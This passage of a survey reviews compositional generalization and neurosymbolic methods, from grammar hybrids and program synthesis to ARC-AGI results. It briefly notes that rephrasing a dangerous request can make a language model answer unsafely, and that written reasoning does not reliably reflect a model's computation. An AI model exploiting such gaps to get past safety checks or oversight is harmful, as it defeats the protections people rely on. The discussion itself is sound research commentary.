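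Shaw and colleagues then proposed a hybrid of a grammar and T5. The grammar consists of rules that pair a piece of a question with a piece of its answer. For SCAN, one such rule turns "X after Y" into the answer for Y followed by the answer for X. Nobody writes these rules by hand. The method starts with one rule for every training example, which reproduces the training data perfectly but is useless for anything else. It then repeatedly adds a more general rule if this allows it to remove others and lowers the total

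size of the grammar − Σ log₂(derivations that give the right answer / all derivations).

A derivation is one way of applying the rules to a question. If a question has four derivations and only one gives the right answer, the question adds 2 to the total. The method therefore prefers a small grammar that leaves little doubt about the answer. A neural network then learns to choose among the derivations. If the grammar has no derivation for a question, the hybrid uses T5's answer instead.

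| Test | T5 base (%) | Grammar alone (%) | Questions the grammar answers (%) | Correct when it answers (%) | Hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer commands | 14.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 39.1 | 37.4 | 43.3 | 86.4 | 52.2 |
| GeoQuery, new compounds | 54.3 | 41.1 | 43.7 | 94.1 | 56.6 |
| Spider, random | 82.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 87.5 | 81.8 |

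The hybrid helped most on the split with longer queries. The table implies that, of the questions there that the grammar could answer, T5 alone got about 56% right and the grammar got 86% right. On the split with new compounds, T5 alone already got about 89% of such questions right, so the grammar had little to add. The grammar didn't help with the questions it couldn't answer, and T5 got only about a quarter of those right on each split.

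On Spider the grammar almost never produced an answer. Its rules pair one stretch of the question with one stretch of the query, but SQL, the language used to query these databases, often spreads a single idea over several clauses. The grammar also has to match the words in its rules exactly, so it can't handle new phrasings. The hybrid does little harm in such cases because the grammar usually gives no answer when it fails, whereas CGPS imposes its assumption on every question.

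### Teaching general models to recombine

Later work reached similar results with ordinary networks by changing how they are trained. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer with a method called meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on a long series of small tasks instead of one fixed language. In each task, the words have new meanings, and the network has to use a few examples of them to interpret new combinations. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created these tasks by shuffling the meanings of the words.

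The error rate fell from 99.27% to 0.22% on the "jump" split, and from 51.13% to 0.04% on a split that leaves out "around right". In a separate experiment with an invented language, people gave the rule-following answer in 80.7% of cases and the network did so in 82.4%. The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one symbol.

The shuffling still depends on the designer's knowledge, because it teaches the network that words of the same type are interchangeable, just as rotated copies of a molecule teach a network that orientation doesn't matter. The network did not learn structure that the shuffling leaves out. It got every command wrong on the length split, and every sentence wrong in three categories with new structures in COGS, a test of translating English sentences into logical form. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method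 works when a new task resembles the training tasks, even if the individual questions are new.

Large language models needed much less task-specific training. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, report that such models could already solve SCAN with suitable prompts. Their method prompts a model to work out the grammatical structure of a CFQ question, uses that structure to choose helpful examples, and then has the model build the query step by step. It set a new record on CFQ with 1% of the usual training data. The model is general, but the prompt now contains the designer's knowledge that questions have parts.

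Small networks trained from scratch still need help with compositional generalization. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a transformer trained directly on SCAN failed on longer commands and new templates. The paper's model, MIRAGE, scored 99.59% after training on randomly generated grammars, but it needs SCAN's grammar as part of its input. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) observes that the methods with near-perfect scores either add training data or change the architecture drastically, and that nobody has shown the new architectures to work at scale beyond these tests. Research on training methods continues, for example in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ.

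### Sutton's bitter lesson

This history resembles a pattern that the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton described shortly before most of it happened. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the premise that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computation were fixed, in which case human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a system. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

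Sutton supports this with the history of four fields. In chess, a program using deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, while many researchers had been trying to build in human understanding of the game. In Go, search and learning from self-play had similar success about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that built in knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. In each case, he argues, built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

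He concludes that researchers should build in only general methods that can discover structure, chiefly search and learning. They should not build in what people know about space, objects or symmetries, because the world's complexity is endless. This advice would rule out most neurosymbolic architectures except as temporary measures.

The results on language partly support Sutton. CGPS beat general networks on the task that inspired it but lost to them on CFQ, where pretrained models kept improving with size. But size did not help T5 with longer SCAN commands, where the largest model did worst. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports a similar limit to scaling in vision. In its controlled experiments, models learned to handle new combinations when the training data covered more different combinations, and adding more data alone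 was not enough. A general method therefore still depends on varied data, whether from people or from some large natural source.

### Structure inside the general models

One reply to Sutton is that successful general models also contain designed structure. Sutton himself notes that modern computer vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Transformers, the basis of today's language models, have attention, which lets information at one position in a text select information at another. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare this to how a conventional computer looks up an item in memory, an operation central to computing with symbols. Changes to how transformers represent positions have also substantially improved their handling of longer inputs.

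This reply shows that building in nothing would be a mistake, but Sutton does not recommend that. Attention encodes no facts about grammar, and it makes good use of more computation and data. CGPS encodes a particular theory of how words relate to answers, and that theory was wrong for CFQ. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which kinds of structure remain useful as models grow. Convolution and attention have remained useful across many tasks. Exact rotation symmetry in molecular models is a harder case because it still gives the best force predictions on some large datasets, but AlphaFold 3 succeeded without it.

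### Scarce data and required guarantees

Sutton's premise concerns computation, and cheaper computation does not produce more data of every kind. DeLong (2025), reposting Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asked within what limits the lesson holds, and the supply of data is one possible limit. For example, there is only one record of the Earth's past weather, and it grows only as time passes. Text is plentiful, but Griffiths and colleagues note that language models learn from trillions of words, while people need roughly 10 million to 100 million. Models trained on that smaller amount have much weaker language skills. In language too, built-in structure can make up for scarce examples. On a small invented language with 14 training examples, NeSS answered every test question correctly, while an ordinary sequence model answered 2.5% correctly.

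However, a model can have plenty of relevant data even when there are few examples of the task itself. Drozdov and colleagues needed only 1% of CFQ's training questions because their model had already learned a great deal from other text. The argument from scarcity is therefore strongest where no large related source exists, and weaker for any task that resembles ordinary writing or computer code.

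Sutton's examples compare methods by overall performance, which is a separate matter from guarantees. More computation can make errors rarer without ruling any of them out. The grammar in Shaw and colleagues' hybrid returns only queries that follow the rules of the query language, however little data it had. This guarantees only that the query is well formed, not that it matches the question, and 13.6% of the grammar's answers on the split with longer GeoQuery queries were wrong. The guarantee also doesn't apply when the hybrid uses T5's answer. A designer could keep it by letting the general model choose only among valid continuations of a query, a technique that Furrer and colleagues describe as common in translating questions into SQL. This adds a small amount of fixed structure to a large general model and does not require a theory of English.

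### The role that symbols keep

*Whither symbols*, by Griffiths, SCAN co-creator Lake and colleagues, reconsiders an old argument that human minds must work with symbols because people combine ideas systematically, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks supposedly could not do these things. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern networks do them to a comparable degree. For example, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. They conclude that these abilities no longer show that human thought uses symbols internally.

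They still see a role for symbols, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves (the computational level) and the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level). The mathematics of lift explains why wings have their shape, while muscles and feathers explain how a particular bird flies. Similarly, grammar and logic can describe the problem that a mind or a network solves, even if it doesn't apply grammatical or logical rules internally. Networks may approximate grammar and logic very well without reproducing them exactly.

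In the evidence Griffiths and colleagues cite, the networks that show these abilities all learned from data generated by symbolic systems, such as language, computer code, mathematics and artificial grammars. They take this as a sign that symbols matter for describing the problem. For a designer, it also means that people supplied the structure through the training data, which influences what the network learns but guarantees nothing about its output. Griffiths and colleagues also list remaining gaps of the kind a hard constraint would prevent. For example, changing the capitalization, spelling or tone of a dangerous request can lead a language model to respond unsafely, even though the request means the same thing.

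## Finding the structure when nobody can supply it

Shaw and colleagues specified only the form a grammar rule could take, and a learning method found the rules. The same approach works for logical rules, programs and network wiring. Defining what to search through takes less knowledge than writing down the answer, but a less constrained search takes more computation.

### Learning logical rules by gradient descent

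Suppose a database records who is whose parent, and nobody has defined "grandparent". *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2018) introduces ∂ILP, a method that learns such definitions. The designer supplies a template, which fixes how many rules define the new relation, how many extra variables each rule may use, and whether a rule may refer to helper relations that the method invents. Each rule has at most two conditions. ∂ILP lists every rule that fits the template, scores each one, and converts the scores into weights with a softmax.

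In a simplified case with three candidate rules, Ann is Ben's parent and Ben is Cat's parent. The training examples are "Ann is Cat's grandparent" (true) and "Ann is Ben's grandparent" (false).

| X is a grandparent of Y if... | Conclusions | Weight at the start | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is a parent of Z, and Z is a parent of Y | Ann of Cat | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z | Ann of Ben | 0.33 | 0.14 |
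| Z is a parent of X, and Z is a parent of Y | Ben of Ben, Cat of Cat | 0.33 | 0.23 |

At the start, the model gives both training statements a probability of one third, so the loss is −ln(1/3) − ln(2/3) = 1.50. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three scores are −0.83, 0.67 and 0.17. A gradient descent step of size 1 gives the weights in the last column. The second rule loses the most weight because it supports the false statement. The third supports neither statement, but lowering its score leaves more weight for the first rule.

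The full method gives weights to pairs of rules, because some definitions need two. For example, a parent is an ancestor, and so is a parent of an ancestor. It also applies the rules for a fixed number of rounds, so each round can use conclusions from earlier ones. After training, a person can read the rules with the highest weights and apply them to a family of any size. A few wrong labels have little effect, whereas a classical rule learner that must fit every example finds no solution when one label is wrong.

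With one known relation and one extra variable, there are 24 usable rules with two different conditions. Two known relations give 98 rules, and ten give 2,490. The method assigns a weight to each pair of rules, which squares these numbers, so ten relations require about 6.2 million weights. It also stores a value for every statement that could be true, and Evans and Grefenstette name memory as its main limitation.

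A template can also be too restrictive. A great-grandparent is three parent links away, so a single rule with two conditions can't define "great-grandparent" from "parent" alone. If rules are limited to two conditions, the template has to allow a helper relation, which training could then turn into "grandparent".

### A library that grows

Programs can express far more than pairs of rules, so they are harder to search for. Suppose a programming language has 20 basic operations, called primitives, and the shortest program for a task is eight operations long. There are 20⁸, or about 26 billion, sequences of that length. If four of the eight operations often occur together and the language offers them as a single function, the program shortens to five operations chosen from 21, and there are 21⁵, or about 4 million, sequences.

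DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) finds such functions itself. It starts with a set of primitives and a collection of tasks, each consisting of example inputs and outputs, and repeats three stages. It first searches for programs that solve the tasks. It then looks for fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds one to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. For example, three programs of eight operations with a four-operation fragment in common take 24 symbols. Defining the fragment once takes four symbols, and the shortened programs take five each, for a total of 19. With only one such program, the total would rise from 8 to 9, so DreamCoder would not add the fragment.

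In the last stage, DreamCoder trains a neural network to predict from a task's examples which functions the solution uses. The network learns from solved tasks and from invented ones, which DreamCoder makes by running random programs built from its library. The search tries programs from most to least probable, according to the network. If the right program takes eight choices and the network gives each a probability of one half, the program has a probability of 1/256, so it must be among the first 256 that the search tries.

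In a test on 60 physics formulas, DreamCoder began with arithmetic and a few list operations. It built up functions for working with vectors and had solved 93% of the tasks after eight rounds. In another test, it began with a few primitives from a 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and rediscovered standard ways of processing lists. That took about five days on 64 processors for 20 simple tasks.

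The designer still chooses the primitives and the tasks. Some tasks have to be easy, because a search that solves nothing in the first round produces no fragments to collect. The tasks also have to share parts. The notes to one puzzle-solving program, *arc agi*, describe searching without a library as wasteful, because the search has to learn every concept again for every task.

### Searching for a network's wiring

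Xu and colleagues expected that designers who know no algorithm for a task would need to search automatically over network structures. Architecture search does this by trying many designs. In an early example, *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le trained 12,800 candidate networks on 800 graphics processors.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) made the search much cheaper in *DARTS*. They search for a small building block and stack copies of it to make the network. The block has four internal points. Each point takes in two earlier outputs and applies one of seven operations, such as a convolution, to each of them. This gives 49 × 147 × 294 × 490, or about a billion, possible blocks. Instead of training them one by one, DARTS runs all the operations at once on every connection and mixes their outputs:

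output = Σ over operations o of weight(o) × o(x).

Training adjusts the weights, and the strongest operations remain in the final network. This takes about four processor-days, compared with about 2,000 for an earlier trial-and-error search.

DARTS found a design with an error of 2.76% on a standard collection of small photographs, compared with 2.65% for the earlier search. The best of a few random designs from the same space had an error of 3.29%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the space of designs, for which people had chosen the operations, the size of the block and the way to stack copies.

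The mixture has the same form as the one used to choose between two layouts in SQOOP, and training likewise barely changes its weights once two designs fit the examples equally well. A search can find a structure that generalizes only if such structures score better on the examples used to compare designs.

### Programs written by language models

Language models trained on huge amounts of existing code can write programs without searching from scratch. Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023) used one in *ViperGPT* to answer questions about pictures. The language model receives a question and a documented list of Python functions that use pretrained vision models to find objects, check their properties or estimate their depth. It then writes a short program, which an ordinary Python interpreter runs. If the question is how to share muffins fairly between children, the program finds and counts the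 muffins and the children, then divides.

ViperGPT does the same work as a neural module network, but without any training on the task. On GQA, a set of multi-step questions about photographs, it scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for the best general vision-language model at the time that had also not trained on the task. The designer writes only the list of functions, but no correct program exists for a question about a property that none of them can detect.

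### Prompted models and trained networks on five tasks

ViperGPT did not show how well prompted models read symbols compared with networks trained to do so. Stein and colleagues tested this with fixed programs. They compared eleven general models with two trained systems, Scallop and ISED, and prompted the general models with two to nine examples per symbol. The table gives the accuracy of the best system of each kind. The last column covers the cases that only the trained system got right, and gives the share in which its network also identified the symbols correctly.

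| Task | Trained (%) | Prompted (%) | True symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 97.5 | 86.0 | Not measured |
| Handwritten formulas | 96.6 | 71.0 | Not measured |
| Family relationships in text | 40.0 | 79.0 | 0 |
| Plant species from a leaf | 82.3 | 50.9 | 16 |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0 | 90.0 | 14 |

The trained systems did better on three tasks and worse on the other two. Stein and colleagues conclude that the trained systems' advantage comes overwhelmingly from wrong symbols that happen to give the right answer. This is a broader form of the reasoning shortcut, because it includes cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols can lead to the right answer. In one story about a family, the prompted model extracted the correct facts, but the program had no rule for deriving the answer from them. The trained network produced a false fact, that Benjamin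 was Timothy's son, and the program then answered correctly.

The evidence for this conclusion is uneven. Of the three tasks on which the trained systems led, Stein and colleagues checked the symbols only in the leaf task. Digit addition has no shortcuts when the network reads each image separately and the training data are complete, so the trained network's lead there probably comes from reading digits more accurately. Its 97.5% accuracy on five digits implies that it read about 99.5% of individual digits correctly, while the prompted model's 86.0% implies about 97%.

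Some of that skill applied only to one dataset. One handwritten digit looked more like a 1 but had the label 2, and the trained network read it as a 2. When Stein and colleagues added 3% random noise to the images, too little to affect their visibility, the trained systems lost 21 points on the formulas and the prompted ones lost 6. On leaves, the trained systems lost 11 points and the prompted ones lost 6.

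The leaf program is a decision tree, taken from a plant database, that identifies a species from its leaf's edge, shape and texture. The photographs have no labels for these properties, so Stein and colleagues asked people to judge Scallop's descriptions. They chose leaves whose species Scallop identified correctly and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did not, and whose edge, shape or texture the two described differently. Ten people, who did not need to know any botany, answered 15 questions about each property. The table shows how often they rejected Scallop's description and how far they agreed with one another, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

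| Property | Scallop's description rejected (%) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8 | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0 | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7 | 0.05 |

People accepted the trained network's descriptions about half the time and often disagreed with one another, so these results don't clearly show that the network was wrong. They suggest that the photographs don't reliably show the information the program needs, especially about texture. If so, no symbol reader could score well by reporting only what the photographs show, and the prompted models' low score partly reflects the choice of program.

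Keeping a program helped the prompted models. As the family stories and CLEVR questions required more steps, Gemini with a program stayed accurate, while the same model reasoning in words fell behind. Stein and colleagues accept that training still makes sense for specialized subjects with little pretraining data and for devices that can't run a large model.

Newer models have overtaken all eleven models in this comparison, so the gaps no longer describe what general models can do. In 2025, Stein and colleagues already thought that the main difficulty had shifted from reading symbols to deciding which symbols and which program a task needs. When they asked ChatGPT to write and run code for a CLEVR question, it wrote the wrong program.

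### ARC-AGI: a new rule for every task

The ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, test whether a solver can find a rule that nobody has supplied. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only notions that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness, but no two puzzles have the same rule. A designer therefore can't write the rules in advance, and a few examples aren't enough to train an ordinary network (Case and Danger, 2026, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

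ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute-force search can solve and usually combines two or more rules in one puzzle. According to the organizers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two people without training.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) notes that a program can reproduce all the examples and still be wrong. If the largest shape in every example is also the top-left one, "paint the largest shape red" and "paint the top-left shape red" both fit. Suppose one in 100 candidate programs is right, and one in 200 of the wrong ones fits the examples by chance. Then only about two thirds of the programs that fit are right, and the solver needs another criterion to choose among them.

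Case and Danger's system, AlexNot, favors programs that compress the examples, meaning short programs that leave little unexplained. It has no neural network and searches by evolution, repeatedly changing and selecting candidate programs, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers for the basic notions. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition scored a similar 12.6% but cost more than 5,000 times as much. However, the competition used hidden puzzles, while anyone choosing primitives can look at the public ones.

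Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the neural system that won in 2025 with 24.0%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. They do not recommend returning to purely symbolic systems.

*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) keeps a hand-made programming language but lets a small, 4-billion-parameter language model propose the first programs. Fixed code first divides each grid into objects and colours and names them, so the designer supplies the symbols as well as the language. The model generally reasons in the right direction, but the details become clear only when it has to write a program.

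Language models can also write programs in a general-purpose language such as Python, which has no puzzle knowledge built in. Early results on ARC-AGI-2 were poor: Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, reports a score of 1.67% after three months of work. Berman's system, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, evolves candidate rules. It scored 29.4%, a record in 2025, after its rules changed from Python functions to plain English. An English rule can state an idea loosely, but no interpreter can run it exactly, so a language model has to apply it.

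By December 2026, language models that wrote and tested programs did far better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) uses an openly available model to run independent agents that write transformation programs, test them in separate workspaces and pass them to another stage for revision. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors, twelve hours and no internet access. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best score in that year's competition was 91.25% on private puzzles. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Like AlexNot, it had no pretraining on text, but it scored higher.

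General models score even higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. A year earlier, ARC Prize (2025) listed the best commercial model at 37.6%. The table sets these scores beside AlexNot's, but the comparison is only approximate because the company models were tested on semi-private puzzles, which the organizers don't publish.

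| System | Date | Puzzles | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 2026 | Public | 13.33 | $0.000035 |
| Winner of the 2025 competition | November 2025 | Private | 24.0 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Semi-private | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement system | December 2025 | Semi-private | 54 | $30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open model) | August 2026 | Semi-private | 42.4 | $0.45 |
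| Winner of the 2026 competition | December 2026 | Private | 91.25 | Not listed |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | Semi-private | 95.8 | Not listed |

The gap of more than 80 points between AlexNot and GPT-6.2 is far too large for the difference in puzzles to explain. Hand-chosen primitives are no longer a competitive way to find an unknown rule, though they remain attractive where computation is extremely scarce or where a person must be able to read the whole solution.

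### Models that build their own symbols

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small games with no stated rules or goal. The player receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions and must discover everything else by acting.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (July 2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had general models write each game's rules as an executable program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this procedure and 13.33% without it. The comparison favours the procedure somewhat, because when a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again at a higher effort setting and counted the better result. They supplied the method of writing down a hypothesis and testing it, but no facts about any game.

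Two months later, GPT-6 Astra produced much of this structure without such a procedure. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and the order in which actions had to be taken. When it could also run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a path-finder, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols. It also compared its predictions with what it observed. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

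Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued for neurosymbolic AI, reads these notes as a vindication, though he leaves open how robust the ability is (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). The result supports both sides of the argument over built-in structure. The model solves new problems by building explicit symbols and rules, which neurosymbolic designers expected a good solution to need. But no designer put those symbols there, and the architecture doesn't require the model to use them.

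### A program inside the model and a tool beside it

Every answer from the digit adder passes through the addition rule, so its answer always follows from the digits it reads, whatever its weights are. A language model that can call a calculator or a proof checker can also ignore the tool, so its hypothesis class is unrestricted. This avoids the damage that a wrong built-in program does, but access to the tool doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the output.

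Suppose 60% of the proofs that a model writes are valid, and the model skips the checker a quarter of the time. Even if it discards every proof that fails a check, it returns an invalid proof in 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%, of cases. If the surrounding software accepts only proofs that have passed the checker, the system never returns an invalid one. It then gives no answer in 40% of cases after one attempt, and in 0.4³, or about 6%, after three attempts if they fail independently. The guarantee comes from requiring every proof to pass the checker, which is a hard constraint on the whole system but doesn't restrict how the model searches.

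Such a guarantee covers only the condition that the checker tests. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement it receives, but someone has to make sure that statement is the intended one. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces the same problem back to the first attempts, in the 1960s and 1970s, to derive programs from logical specifications. A specification of sorting, for example, must say that the output is in order and that it contains the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Arnania and colleagues note that writing a complete specification is often as hard as writing the program. The designer no longer has to know how to solve the problem but must still know exactly what counts as a solution. In ARC-AGI, the only specification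 is a handful of examples, so a program can pass every available check and fail on the test grid.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues for keeping some symbols inside the computation, as several readable checkpoints that the model's later steps depend on. Changing a checkpoint then necessarily changes what follows. In a customer-service system, one checkpoint could be the refund amount, which a person or a rule could inspect and correct before the system pays out. A language model's written reasoning isn't such a checkpoint, because it doesn't reliably reflect the computation that produces the answer.

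Yang also explains why nobody has built such a model for general use. Experts can write the symbols for a narrow field, but the Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, showed how hard it is to write them for everything. Yang suggests merging the many symbolic systems that already exist and using data to extend them.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give some idea of how much worse a model might perform if it had to rely on readable checkpoints. In the standard test, the model could carry forward only the visible notes it kept, and it scored 62.7%. It scored 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and had a method for condensing long histories. GPT-6.2 Astra had a similar gap, scoring 70.3% on the standard test and 100% with its hidden reasoning. The readable notes were useful, but both models played much better when they did not have to rely on them alone.
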